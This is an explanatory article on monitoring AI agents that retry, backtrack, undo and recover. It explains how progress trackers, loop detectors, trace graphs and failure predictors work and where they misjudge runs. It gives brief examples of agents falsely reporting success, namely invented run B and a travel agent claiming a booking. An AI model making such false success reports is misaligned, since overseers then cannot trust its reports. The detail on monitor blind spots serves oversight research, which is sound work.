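# Overseeing AI agents that backtrack, retry, undo and recover

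## What forward-only oversight means, with one example run

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works toward a goal by calling tools, running commands, editing files or filling in web pages. The model reads the result of each action and then chooses the next. This cycle can continue for dozens or hundreds of steps, and the log of a long task can exceed one hundred thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). People who deploy agents therefore rely on software to follow the work, estimate its progress and raise an alarm when it goes wrong.

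Forward-only oversight assumes that the stages of an agent's work follow one another in order, and that every step either adds something or ruins the attempt for good. Much of the software for overseeing agents makes this assumption, but agents seldom work that way. They repeat actions, return to earlier choices, reverse changes and repair their own mistakes.

### Runs, traces and monitors

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first step to the last. A trace is the recorded log of that run. Usage varies: Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the maker of the Claude models, has "trial" for the run and "transcript" for the record, and many papers use "trajectory" for either. Duan, Jia and colleagues, in *When to Intervene?* (2026), write the trace up to step t as

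τ(t) = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here o₀ is what the agent observes at the start, and each later step adds the agent's reasoning r, its action a and the observation o that the action produced. A prefix is a trace that stops at step t, before the run is over, and it is the only trace available while the agent is still working.

Logs commonly keep an agent's inputs and outputs but keep its reasoning and permissions less consistently, according to Wang, Sun and colleagues' survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026). A trace can also differ from what happened. In Anthropic's example, an AI travel agent ends its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

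A monitor is any tool that reads a trace, during or after the run, and judges it. It may be a few lines of code, a trained model or a second language model with instructions. Monitors fall into six families according to what they put out:

- Progress trackers estimate how much of the task is done, usually as a number from 0 to 1.
- Step scorers give each step a grade. Many of them are process reward models, which developers train to score the individual steps of a solution or run. An outcome reward model, by contrast, scores only the final answer.
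- Loop detectors raise a flag when an agent keeps repeating itself without result.
- Failure warnings turn a prefix into an estimated risk that the run will fail.
- Procedure checks list broken rules. A typical rule, taken from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), is that an irreversible action on an object requires a prior approval for that object.
- Final-state checks pass or fail what the run left behind, such as the contents of a database and the agent's last message.

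Some monitors, including many failure warnings, are trajectory classifiers, which sort whole or partial runs into classes such as sound and failing. Monitors also differ in when they check. The monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examines each action after the agent chooses it and before the agent carries it out, whereas a final-state check happens only after the run ends.

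### Retries, backtracks, undos and recoveries

"Backward move" means any retry, backtrack or undo. Recovery is separate because it describes where the agent ends up, however it got there.

- A retry is doing the same or nearly the same action again after it failed or met a refusal. Example: a web page times out, and the agent requests it again.
- A backtrack is a return to an earlier stage or choice in order to take another path. Example: after failing to fix a bug in the login code, the agent goes back to searching for the cause and turns to the database code.
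- An undo is an action meant to reverse the effect of an earlier action. Example: the agent deletes a calendar entry that it put on the wrong day.
- A recovery takes the agent from an error back to a state from which it can complete the task correctly. Example: the agent has overwritten a settings file, notices, and rebuilds the file from a backup.

The words "nearly the same" in the definition of a retry matter more for agents than for ordinary software. A conventional program can resend the same request with an identifying key, so the receiving system recognises the duplicate and ignores it. An agent's model writes the request again from scratch. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the second version may differ in content and form, and a key derived from the original may no longer match. The receiving system can then treat the retry as a new request and carry out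 the action twice.

The definition of an undo uses the word "meant" for a similar reason. An undo can fail or reverse only part of what happened, and some changes to outside systems cannot be reversed from any checkpoint (a saved copy of an earlier state). Even a thorough reversal leaves a difference. In *AgentRewind* (2026), a rewind restores both the text the model works from and the part of the environment under the system's control, but the agent keeps a short note of what it learned from the abandoned attempt, such as a hypothesis that turned out to be false.

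Duan and colleagues count either an effective rollback or a valid alternative path as recovery. In one of their examples, a web agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's page at step 8 to resume the query. This counts as recovery from that one error, even if the agent later fails the task. An agent can also recover from an error without noticing it. Duan and colleagues describe an imagined shopping agent that flips uselessly between two product pages, then picks the right product on evidence it already had, without ever mentioning the loop.

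Backward moves and recoveries don't always coincide. An agent can move backward into an error by undoing a correct edit. It can also recover by moving forward, for instance by writing a new function that makes a faulty one irrelevant.

### Runs A and B

The two runs below are invented. In each, an agent has to repair a program until all four of its tests pass. The table shows run A. Its last column gives the high-water mark, which is the most progress made so far, even if the agent has since lost some of it.

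| Step | Action in run A | Tests passing after the step | High-water mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read code | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Edit file A | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Run tests | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Edit file B | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Wrong edit to file C | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Run tests | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | Second edit to file C fails with an error | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | Undo the change to file C | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | Run tests | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | Edit file D | 4 | 4 |
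| 11 | Run tests | 4 | 4 |

Run B is identical up to step 7. There the agent stops and reports success, with one test passing.

*ProCredit* (2026) defines progress as the share of acceptance checks that pass in the current state. With four tests, this is the number passing divided by four. Reading a file leaves progress unchanged, a good edit raises it, and a bad edit can lower it. In run A, progress goes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1. In run B, it reaches a maximum of 0.75 and ends at 0.25.

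The error is the edit at step 5. At step 7 the agent retries with nearly the same edit, which fails and leaves the code unchanged. Step 8 is an undo that restores the program to its state after step 4. The agent then moves from file C to file D, so steps 8 to 10 are also a backtrack. The repeated test runs are not retries, because each one worked and returned a result.

The counts in the table describe the program itself, but the trace contains them only at steps 3, 6, 9 and 11, where the agent ran the tests. Someone reading along would learn of the damage from step 5 only at step 6, and would have no evidence until step 9 that the undo at step 8 had worked. Run B's trace includes a result of one test out of four at step 6, and nothing after it to support the claim of success.

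The first seven steps of runs A and B are identical. Any monitor that reads only those steps must therefore judge the two runs alike, apart from random variation, even though one ends in a complete repair and the other in a false report.

### Four forms of the assumption

The forward-only assumption takes four forms. A monitor can contain one of them without the others.

*Progress never falls.* Much of the work on progress trackers has been done in robotics, where a common training label for a successful run of T steps is the fraction of time elapsed, so step t gets the value t/T. *UR-VC* (2026) notes that this label can only rise. Qin, Lu and colleagues name the assumption in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), where "monotonic" means that progress never decreases. On run A, the time label rises from 4/11 (0.36) at step 4 to 5/11 (0.45) at step 5, while the share of passing tests drops from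 0.75 to 0.25.

*A passed stage stays passed.* Here the tool may measure the current state correctly but never revises which stages it has marked as passed. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) records a milestone as the earliest step at which a given event occurs. If the event is "three tests pass", runs A and B both reach it at step 4, and the milestone stays recorded even though run B finishes with only one test passing. This is right for some milestones, such as opening the faulty file, which an agent cannot undo, but it causes problems for milestones that an agent can lose. *MOST* (2026), which deals with robots that move and handle objects, lowers measured progress when a reversible milestone no longer holds and reports the furthest point reached as a separate number.

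*An error is never repaired.* The clearest written version comes from Jia, Fang and colleagues, in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on scoring the steps of mathematical reasoning. Let y(t) be 1 if the first t steps contain a logical error and 0 if they do not. Then

y(t+1) ≥ y(t)

because any extension of a faulty prefix is still faulty. Transferred to run A, the label is 0 for steps 1 to 4 and 1 from step 5 onward, including step 11, when all four tests pass. As a record that an error occurred, this is accurate. It misleads once a designer reads it as a statement about the present condition of the work, since runs A and B then look equally bad. Jia and colleagues set out the rule for reasoning without self-correction and treat backtracking separately, a restriction that is easy to lose when someone carries the idea over to agents.

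Assuming that an undone action left nothing behind is harmless in run A. After step 8, file C is as it was before the wrong edit, and a check that compares files would find no trace of steps 5 to 8. But if the test run at step 6 had sent an email to a real customer, restoring the file would not have unsent it, and a check of the final files alone would miss the email.

The reverse mistake is to treat every attempted action as an effect. *AgentEval* (2026) describes an agent whose request named the wrong party to resolve a permission question. The system refused the request, and nothing changed. Scoring only the final state would leave out the recovery that followed, but counting the refused request as a completed change would be wrong. Step 7 of run A is the same kind of attempt, so it belongs in the run's history but left nothing to undo.

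The four forms err in different directions. Permanent ticks and progress that can only rise make run B look better than it is, while permanent errors make run A look worse. A monitor that acts on permanent errors may stop an agent just before it corrects its mistake.

### Why designers assume forward movement

One reason is the training data. Developers who train agents routinely discard failed runs, as Ding observes in *AgentHER* (2026), and the remaining examples tend to start from a clean environment and proceed to a correct result. Qin and colleagues find the same habit in robotics, where developers often treat hesitations and repeated attempts in human demonstrations as noise. Recordings that mark when a mistake began and ended are scarce, so a common substitute is to play parts of successful recordings backwards to get examples of falling progress, as Wang, Niu and colleagues describe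 in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026). Reversed footage can be physically implausible and may not resemble a real mistake and its repair. Better examples take deliberate work, as in *ReTerm* (2026), for which Xie, Feng and colleagues saved the broken computer environments left by failed attempts, then had a stronger model continue from the damage.

The assumption also fitted earlier language models rather well. They wrote short chains of reasoning and rarely reconsidered them, so a mistake usually ruined everything after it. People who labelled steps for training could stop at the first error and lose little, as Yang, He and colleagues explain in *Beyond the First Error* (2025). Models that write long chains often correct themselves partway, and labels that stop at the first error leave out those corrections.

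A raw trace lists steps only in chronological order, a limitation that Liu, Chen and colleagues stress in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025). In run A's log, step 8 follows step 7, and no field marks it as a return to the state after step 4. A tool that reads the log from top to bottom will therefore treat a step's position in the log as its position in the task, unless the tool's designer adds a way to distinguish the two.

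Simple rules written in ordinary code are also fast and easy to debug, and they give the same answer every time, though Anthropic warns that they are brittle when a valid run departs from the expected pattern. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) includes a rule that withholds the agent's answer at the second tool error. The whole monitor takes a median of seven microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds of language-model time. Counting errors requires storing only one number. To tell whether a later edit has restored what an earlier one removed, a monitor must store past states and compare them, or at least link each action to the one it reverses. This extra work need not take long. Liu and colleagues' own monitor keeps a running graph of the agent's actions, including returns to earlier ones, and adds less than ten milliseconds.

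## Turning traces into a model that shows repeated and reversed work

A log gives every step its own line, so four runs of the same test command look like four separate events. A graph makes the repetition visible because it has one node for each distinct action, with an arrow from each action to the one the agent took next. When the agent repeats an action, the arrow leads back to an existing node. This arrow is called a back edge, and the path it closes is a loop.

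### What counts as the same action

The shape of the graph depends on when two steps count as the same action. Liu and colleagues require the same type of action with the same arguments, so two edits to one file with different text get two nodes. Other rules are looser. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads all the recorded conversations, writes a shared list of activity labels and uses it to label each turn, so different wordings of one activity share a node. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups model calls that share a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model's role.

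Under the strict rule, run A has eight nodes. The four test runs share one, and every other step has its own. The only repeats are the test runs at steps 6, 9 and 11, which are ordinary checks. The retry at step 7 differs slightly from the edit at step 5, so it gets a new node and creates no back edge. A loose rule that groups steps only by the kind of action puts the retry in the same node as the first attempt, but it also puts the useful edits to files A, B and D there.

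*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) compares the arguments of repeated calls, because counting the calls does not show why they were repeated. If the arguments vary a little until one call succeeds, the calls are retries. If they differ systematically, as when the agent searches for each song in a list, the repetition is part of the task. If only a page number goes up, the agent is reading through a long result. In run A, this comparison would link steps 5 and 7, which try nearly the same text in the same file, but would not link them to the edits in other files.

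### Graphectory step by step

Liu and colleagues call their graph Graphectory and designed it mainly for coding agents. They construct it as follows:

1. Split combined commands. An agent may change directory and run a program in a single step, and Graphectory treats these as two actions.
2. Make a node for each distinct action. The node keeps a list of the steps at which the agent took the action, whether it succeeded each time, and what the agent saw. Merging repeats therefore does not erase their separate results.
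3. Add temporal edges, one for each move from an action to the next, marked with the step number. Two nodes can have several such edges between them.
4. Add structural edges, which run from a directory to a file inside it and from a file to a block of code. When the agent's path runs against these edges, it has gone back up from a file to a wider search.
5. Give each action a phase: localization (finding the fault), patching (changing the program) or validation (checking the change). Anything else is "general".

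The loop count is the number of times an agent repeats an earlier action. Run A has ten temporal edges and a loop count of three.

Some commands fit only one phase. For others, the label depends on whether the command works on a test file and whether the agent has already patched anything. Running a test before the first patch is localization, and running it afterwards is validation. One node can therefore carry two phases. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) shows an example in which an agent runs the same script before and after its repair. A small limitation is that the rule treats work as moving only forward, so once the agent has patched something, later tests count as validation, even if it has since undone the patch and started looking for the fault again.

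If we write L, P and V for the three phases and collapse neighbouring repeats, run A becomes LPVPVPVPV. A move from L to P or from P to V follows the expected order. Liu and colleagues call a move back, from P to L, V to P or V to L, a strategic backtrack. To find its cause, they look at the last action before the move. If that action failed, they attribute the backtrack to poor reasoning or poor tool use, and if it succeeded, they treat the move as ordinary revisiting.

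In one example, an agent edits the code, reviews it, reruns a script that reproduces the bug, finds that the bug persists and edits again. The rule correctly marks this return to patching as the result of a mistake, since the earlier edit had not worked.

The rule works less well on run A, where the agent returns from validation to patching at steps 4, 7 and 10, each time after a test run with at least one failing test. If any failing test makes the test run a failed action, the rule marks all three returns, although only the one at step 7 follows damage. Comparing successive results would distinguish that return from the other two, because the number of passing tests goes from two to one and then to three. The undo at step 8 creates no backtrack in the phase sequence because it directly follows another patching action.

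### What 4,000 coding runs showed

Liu and colleagues applied Graphectory to two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral Small and Claude Sonnet 4. Every pairing attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. Of the 4,000 attempts, 27 left empty traces. Merging repeated actions shrank the graphs by 14.7% on average, from 9.6% for OpenHands with Claude to 28.2% for SWE-agent with Devstral.

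Unresolved runs had larger graphs and more back edges than resolved runs. They often ended in localization or patching, while resolved runs almost always ended in validation. The differences in graph measures were statistically significant for most pairings. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception because it ran several rounds of tests even when its repair was correct, so its successful runs also contained many loops.

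The graphs also grew with task difficulty, and Liu and colleagues tested difficulty and failure separately, so some of the extra loops in unresolved runs may reflect harder tasks. The exception was the strongest of the four models, all of which date from mid-2025 or earlier. If newer models test their work as thoroughly, a monitor will learn little about them from a plain loop count.

To find out which repetition was wasteful, Liu and colleagues inspected 15% of the graphs by hand, split equally between resolved and unresolved runs. They defined nine patterns, all in localization or patching, and searched for them in the whole collection. Their automatic rules had also flagged repetition during validation, but they found none of it inefficient when they checked by hand.

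The UnresolvedRetry pattern matches several failed edits in a row to the same file, with no later success. In the most extreme example, SWE-agent with Devstral tried to replace text in one file 183 times, until it reached its spending limit. The EditReversion pattern matches when an agent undoes an edit that had been applied, and it was particularly common in unresolved runs. Yet in the published example, the agent edits a file, sees tests fail and restores the original, which looks like a sensible recovery. Step 8 of run A would match too. EditReversion is therefore better for finding undos than for detecting that something is wrong.

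Liu and colleagues also tried intervening during runs. Their monitor checked for skipped or out-of-order phases, repeating cycles, and long stays in one phase, such as five navigation steps without an edit. For the first two problems, it dropped the latest step and sent the agent a short diagnostic message. For long stays, it kept the step and added advice. They tested the monitor on 86 tasks where such problems had recurred in at least two of three repeat runs.

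| Model with SWE-agent | Tasks | Resolved without monitor | Resolved with monitor | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral Small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

The gains amount to about ten more solved tasks out of 86. The comparison also favours the monitor, because without it a task counted as resolved only if every repeat run that showed the trouble resolved it. Repeating cycles appeared in all of these runs without the monitor and fell to between 0 and 8.9% with it, but part of that drop occurs because the monitor removes the repeated step from the record. The test did not include Claude Sonnet 4, the model for which loops were least informative.

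### Directly-follows graphs and lost work

Graphectory describes one run at a time. Process mining, which developed around business records such as loan applications and help-desk tickets, usually combines many runs. Its simplest model is the directly-follows graph, which has one node for each type of action and an arrow from one type to another if the second ever came immediately after the first. The arrow is usually labelled with the number of times this happened. The graph leaves out the actions' arguments and results.

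If the log distinguishes reading, editing, testing and undoing, run A gives this graph:

| Arrow | Count | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read → Edit | 1 | 1–2 |
| Edit → Test | 3 | 2–3, 5–6, 10–11 |
| Test → Edit | 3 | 3–4, 6–7, 9–10 |
| Edit → Edit | 1 | 4–5 |
| Edit → Undo | 1 | 7–8 |
| Undo → Test | 1 | 8–9 |

The arrow from Edit to Test represents three events with different results. The edit at step 2 gained two passing tests, the edit at step 5 lost two, and the edit at step 10 gained one. If the edit at step 5 had instead repaired the last fault and brought the number of passing tests to four, the first six steps would still be Read, Edit, Test, Edit, Edit, Test, with the same arrows and arrow counts. No calculation that uses only the directly-follows graph can therefore distinguish lost work from gained work.

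The separate Undo node helps a little, but many logs will not have one. When an agent restores a file with its ordinary editing tool, the log records the change as another Edit.

### Automata from twelve trace collections

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such graphs can reveal about failure. The paper builds a finite-state machine from each of twelve public collections of traces, which cover coding, web browsing, desktop work, customer service and other tasks. A finite-state machine is a set of states with rules for which action leads from one state to another.

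They first reduce every message to an activity, such as the name of the tool that the agent called. They then arrange the runs in a prefix tree, where each different history has its own place. Finally they merge all places that share a last activity. If κ(q) is the activity that leads into place q, the rule is

q ~ q′ if and only if κ(q) = κ(q′)

Each machine has one state per activity plus a starting state. It leaves out any transition seen only once, unless that transition is the only way out of its state. The twelve machines have between 7 and 43 states.

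The merge is useful because it gives each state many examples, but it erases the number of attempts. One run may have read the code and made its first edit, while another may have read the code, made the same edit and retried it five times. The prefix tree keeps these runs in separate states, but the merge puts both in the state "Edit", where the machine gives the same probabilities for what comes next. A slightly longer memory does not remove the problem. As *Promoting Simple Agents* (2026) points out, a model that predicts from the last two activities treats the sequences AB and AAAB alike.

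The obvious way to use such a machine is to replay a new run through it and see how much fits. If the machine can follow k of the run's T activities, then

replay fitness = k / T

Replay fitness predicted failure no better than a coin toss, with an AUROC of about 0.50. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. This result makes sense because the machines come from failed and successful runs together. If earlier agents looped between editing and testing, the machine includes that loop, and a new run can repeat it indefinitely and still have perfect fitness.

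Surprise uses the probabilities instead. If the machine is in state q and the agent does a, then

surprise = −log₂ P(a | q)

Surprise measures how unusual a move is, so rare moves get high values. In run A, Test follows Edit three times out of five, while another Edit and an Undo each follow once. With probabilities taken from this run alone, moving from Edit to Test has a surprise of 0.74 bits. Moving from Edit to the wrong edit at step 5 and moving from Edit to the undo at step 8 each have a surprise of 2.32 bits. The mistake and its repair get the same score here because a repair can be as unusual as an error.

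Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on several surprise measures and on features of each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long the messages were and how often errors occurred there. The highest of its nine AUROC results was 0.941, on a telecom customer-service collection, and the lowest was 0.703, on a synthetic coding collection. It scored 0.799 on SWE-agent.

The graph accounts for only part of the predictive performance. In a matched comparison on SWE-agent, features for each state reached an AUROC of 0.813, while simpler features of the activity sequence, such as its length, variety and common pairs, reached 0.793. One of the strongest signs of success was that the agent had submitted its work, which a monitor cannot know halfway through a run. With only the first quarter of each run, the AUROC for SWE-agent was 0.656.

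Loops are also more common in failed runs for some kinds of work and in successful runs for others. Failed SWE-agent runs averaged 54.8 back edges, against 25.3 in successful ones. In WebArena, a collection of web tasks, successful runs looped more, averaging 9.9 back edges against 6.4 in failed ones. A loop threshold taken from coding agents could therefore penalise good web agents.

#### The cycle-rate monitor

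Cho and colleagues also simulated a live monitor with two rules. One uses the cycle rate, which measures how much a run returns to states it has already visited, and the other uses the number of different states visited. On SWE-agent, the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.904. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged runs that fail, with recall, the share of failing runs that the monitor flags. On average, the monitor flagged a run 32% of the way through.

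About 84% of the SWE-agent runs failed, so flagging every run would have been right most of the time and scored an F1 of 0.914. The monitor's published precision of 85.9% is barely above that failure rate. Together with the recall of 95.5%, it implies that the monitor also flagged more than four in five of the successful runs. Stopping every flagged run would save a lot of computation, but it would also stop most of the runs that would have succeeded.

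A stricter threshold works better for automatic action. Every test run with a cycle rate above 0.957 failed, but the rule caught only 11.3% of failures. Part of the signal comes from run length. The SWE-agent machine has 25 states, so a 100-step run must spend at least 75 steps in states it has already visited.

Cho and colleagues identified eight states in the SWE-agent machine where runs could return from a pattern associated with failure to one associated with success. The return happened within two steps in 95.7% of cases, which is a good reason not to stop an agent the first time it enters a suspicious state. It is weaker evidence that agents repair their mistakes. A state records only the kind of action the agent took last, so a run can return to a pattern associated with success while its code is still broken. Quick returns are also easy because about half of all visits go to a single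 central state.

### Repeated work in business logs

Business process analysts have long dealt with repeated work, which they call rework. For example, a claim goes back for a missing signature, or an employee phones the same customer several times. In a directly-follows graph, rework appears as an arrow from an activity to itself or to an earlier one.

Rework makes it harder for software to predict what will happen next. In *Predictive Business Process Monitoring with LSTM Neural Networks*, Tax, Verenich and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs, neural networks that carry a memory along a sequence, to predict the next event in a case. The networks did this better than earlier methods. To predict the rest of a case, the network takes each prediction as its next input. On a log of financial product applications in which many activities were repeated, it predicted runs of the same activity that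 were much too long.

For example, suppose that after a phone call, the next event is another call 60% of the time. A predictor that looks only at the last event and always chooses the most likely next one will predict phone calls forever, although the average streak is only 2.5 calls. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Predictors of Activity Sequences of Business Processes* (Ali, Dumas and Milani, 2023) found excessive repetition in later methods too and traced it to how they choose each next activity. A different selection method made the predicted sequences more accurate.

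An agent monitor can have this problem too. If its model of normal behaviour allows one retry to follow another, it will rate the tenth retry as no more unusual than the second. The monitor has to take the number of consecutive attempts as a separate input.

Models built from agent logs also become outdated because agents gain and lose tools while in use. A company's list of activities, by contrast, stays fairly constant, as Darbari, Salavati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mining the Self-Rewriting System*. A graph built last month may have no node for a tool introduced this week, so a harmless run that uses the tool will fit the graph badly. Even with a fixed set of tools, one agent can take different routes through the same task, and IBM's *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) examines this variability.

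### Linking an action to the one it reverses

The undo at step 8 of run A reverses the edit at step 5, but a directly-follows graph would link it to the failed edit at step 7.

El Yadouni and Li link two calls only if the later one uses a value that could have come only from the earlier one. If an agent creates a calendar entry, receives its identifier and later uses that identifier to delete the entry, the two calls are linked, however many steps separate them. On template-generated travel dialogues, this rule found dependencies with a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.943. Linking calls by how often one directly followed another reached an F1 of only 0.712.

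A provenance graph extends the idea to everything an agent produces. Its nodes are actions and items such as files, identifiers and results, and its edges show which action made an item and which later actions used it. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs these graphs from ordinary logs. It starts with exact matches, such as a file name that appears in one result and a later request. A language model may then propose more links, which the system keeps distinguishable from the exact ones. The work is at an early stage, with ten hand-annotated traces so far.

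Edges in this graph always run forward in time, so it contains no loops, and a repeated action appears as several nodes. The graph works well for showing which action used what, but less well for showing that a file has returned to an earlier state, because the restored file appears as a new item unless something compares its contents with the old version.

### What a trace must record

Most of these difficulties come from information missing from the log. Darbari and colleagues list what the record of each agent step should contain, including the tool, a summary of its arguments, any class of error, the outcome and the parent step. This is a good start, but the summary may hide a small difference between two attempts. The list also lacks the state before and after the action, and any link from an undo to the action it reverses.

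A fuller record of three steps in run A could look like this. X and Y are short codes calculated from the contents of the program's files, so identical files always have the same code.

| Step | Arguments | Outcome | State before | State after | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | File C, new text | Applied | X | Y | – |
| 7 | File C, slightly different text | Error | Y | Y | – |
| 8 | File C, earlier version | Applied | Y | X | Step 5 |

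The full arguments show that step 7 is a retry of step 5, and the unchanged code confirms that the retry had no effect on the files. At step 8 the code returns to X, which shows that the undo restored the files before any further tests are run. At step 9, three tests pass in state X. Only one passed in state Y at step 6, so the monitor can now infer that the edit at step 5 reduced the number of passing tests by two, even though the agent ran no tests between steps 4 and 5.

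## Measuring progress when work can be lost

Comparing state codes can show that an agent has returned to an earlier version of its work, but a measure of progress is needed to show how much of the task that version completes. The three usual measures are the high-water mark, milestones that stay ticked, and the share of time elapsed. None of these can fall, even if the agent destroys all its work.

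### Three measures that only rise

Suppose a task has K checks, such as tests or subgoals. Let f(k, t) be 1 if check k passes in the state after step t, and 0 if it doesn't. Current progress, as in *ProCredit*, is then

c(t) = (1/K) × Σₖ f(k, t)

The high-water mark is the largest value of c so far:

h(t) = max over i ≤ t of c(i)

In *AgentBoard*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this maximum in a benchmark of nine kinds of agent task, including household simulations, text games and web browsing. They wanted to distinguish agents that nearly finish from agents that barely start, because a plain success rate counts both as failures. For example, to put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge completes one of these four subgoals, so the "progress rate" rises from 0 to 0.25. For tasks whose state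 can be compared directly with the goal, they use a similarity score instead of the share of subgoals completed, but still take the maximum.

At the end of run B, the high-water mark is 75%, although only 25% of the tests pass. The high-water mark is reasonable for comparing models, because it gives credit for the furthest point an agent could reach. But it would mislead someone deciding whether to accept run B's program, because it overstates the number of passing tests by two out of four.

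*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) also takes a maximum, but over several attempts at a task instead of over the steps of one attempt. It measures progress at the end of each attempt and keeps the best result. Run B alone would score 0.25. If runs A and B were two attempts at the same task, the pair would score 1, and the score would not reflect the damage in run B.

Milestones that stay ticked follow a slightly different formula, with the maximum inside the sum:

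m(t) = (1/K) × Σₖ max over i ≤ t of f(k, i)

The milestone score is more generous than the high-water mark. Suppose an agent gets tests 1 and 2 of four to pass, then rewrites the program so that only tests 3 and 4 pass. Current progress, c(t), and the high-water mark, h(t), are both 0.5, since no version passed more than two tests. The milestone score, m(t), is 1, because each test passed at some point. In every run, c(t) ≤ h(t) ≤ m(t).

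Designers still build trackers this way. In *ProgressCompass*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), vision-language models, which read both images and text, split a robot's task into steps and check them off. The models may add, correct or reorder open steps, but a step that has passed its check stays passed. If the robot later knocks over a block that it had placed correctly, the step still counts as passed.

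The simplest measure of progress is the share of time elapsed, t/T at step t of a run of T steps. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines progress in an expert's recording this way. The measure works badly when the same job varies in length. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that in recordings of robots folding T-shirts, a fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took.

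Their remedy is to tie the labels to stages. People mark where each stage starts and ends, and the average share of time that stage k takes across all recordings becomes its weight, αₖ. A moment that is a fraction τ of the way through stage k gets the label

y = α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁ + αₖτ

If flattening comes first and takes 40% of the time on average, every flattened shirt gets a label of 0.4. This makes labels comparable between recordings, but within a recording they still only rise. Chen and colleagues also left out recordings with serious mistakes.

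### Value-Order Correlation

The way researchers score a tracker can favour steady rises too. Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced Value-Order Correlation (VOC), which compares the order of a tracker's estimates with the order of the steps:

VOC = rank correlation between (v₁, v₂, …, v_T) and (1, 2, …, T)

A rank correlation replaces each number with its position from smallest to largest, then correlates the positions. It is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. VOC needs no labels except the order of the frames, so it is easy to compute on large collections. It suits expert recordings, in which progress rises over time.

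Run A does not meet that condition. If equal values share their average rank, its true progress at steps 1 to 11 has the ranks 1, 5.5, 5.5, 8, 3, 3, 3, 8, 8, 10.5 and 10.5. Correlating these with the step numbers gives 75/√(110 × 105), or about 0.70. A perfectly accurate tracker would therefore score lower than one that only counts steps, which would get 1.

| Tracker on run A | VOC | Rank correlation with true progress | Mean absolute error |
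|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 |
| High-water mark | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Share of time elapsed | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

VOC puts the three trackers in exactly the wrong order.

The same thing happens with real models. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues showed a vision-language model the frames of a video in order, it tended to output steadily rising progress estimates however well the robot performed. This inflated VOC and made successful and failed runs look alike. They got more informative estimates by shuffling all the frames except the first, so the model had to judge each frame by its content.

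*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) reports a similar trade-off in a tracker trained for robots. Marking every frame with its position in the video raised the tracker's rank correlation with time on unfamiliar demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85. But it lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 when the tracker had to rank failed, nearly successful and successful runs, so anyone who tested only on demonstrations would have chosen the worse tracker.

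A high VOC is also weak evidence that the robot is doing the right task. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, tested trackers on 500 simulated videos, pairing each video once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction about a different object on the table. One tracker, Robometer, had a VOC of 0.983 with the correct instructions. Its progress estimates still rose during about three quarters of the running time with the wrong instructions, although the robot never approached the object they mentioned.

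Someone who already trusts a tracker can also use VOC to judge runs. A perfectly accurate tracker gives −0.06 on run B, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept run A and reject run B. Ma, Hejna and colleagues used that threshold to detect successful runs in six simulated robot tasks and were right 71% of the time. But a low value doesn't always mean a bad run. One large collection of robot recordings averaged −0.01, and many of its low-scoring recordings had camera angles that hid the robot's movements.

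### ReSTEP and REMORA

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues presented ReSTEP, a dataset for testing trackers on lost work. It has 3,156 robot episodes, about 15.7 hours in total, in which robots either move and turn parcels or scan and store medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Only 263 episodes contain mistakes, and every episode ends in success. The data can therefore test whether a tracker follows progress as it is lost and regained, but not whether it recognises a run like B, which never recovers.

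#### Targets that fall

Without errors, the target (the value that the tracker should output) rises in a straight line through each stage. During a marked error, it falls. If v is the progress just before the error, L the error's length in frames and α the rate at which the target had been rising, then the target falls in each frame by

β = min(α, v/L)

After the error, it climbs in a straight line to the value that the stage should end on.

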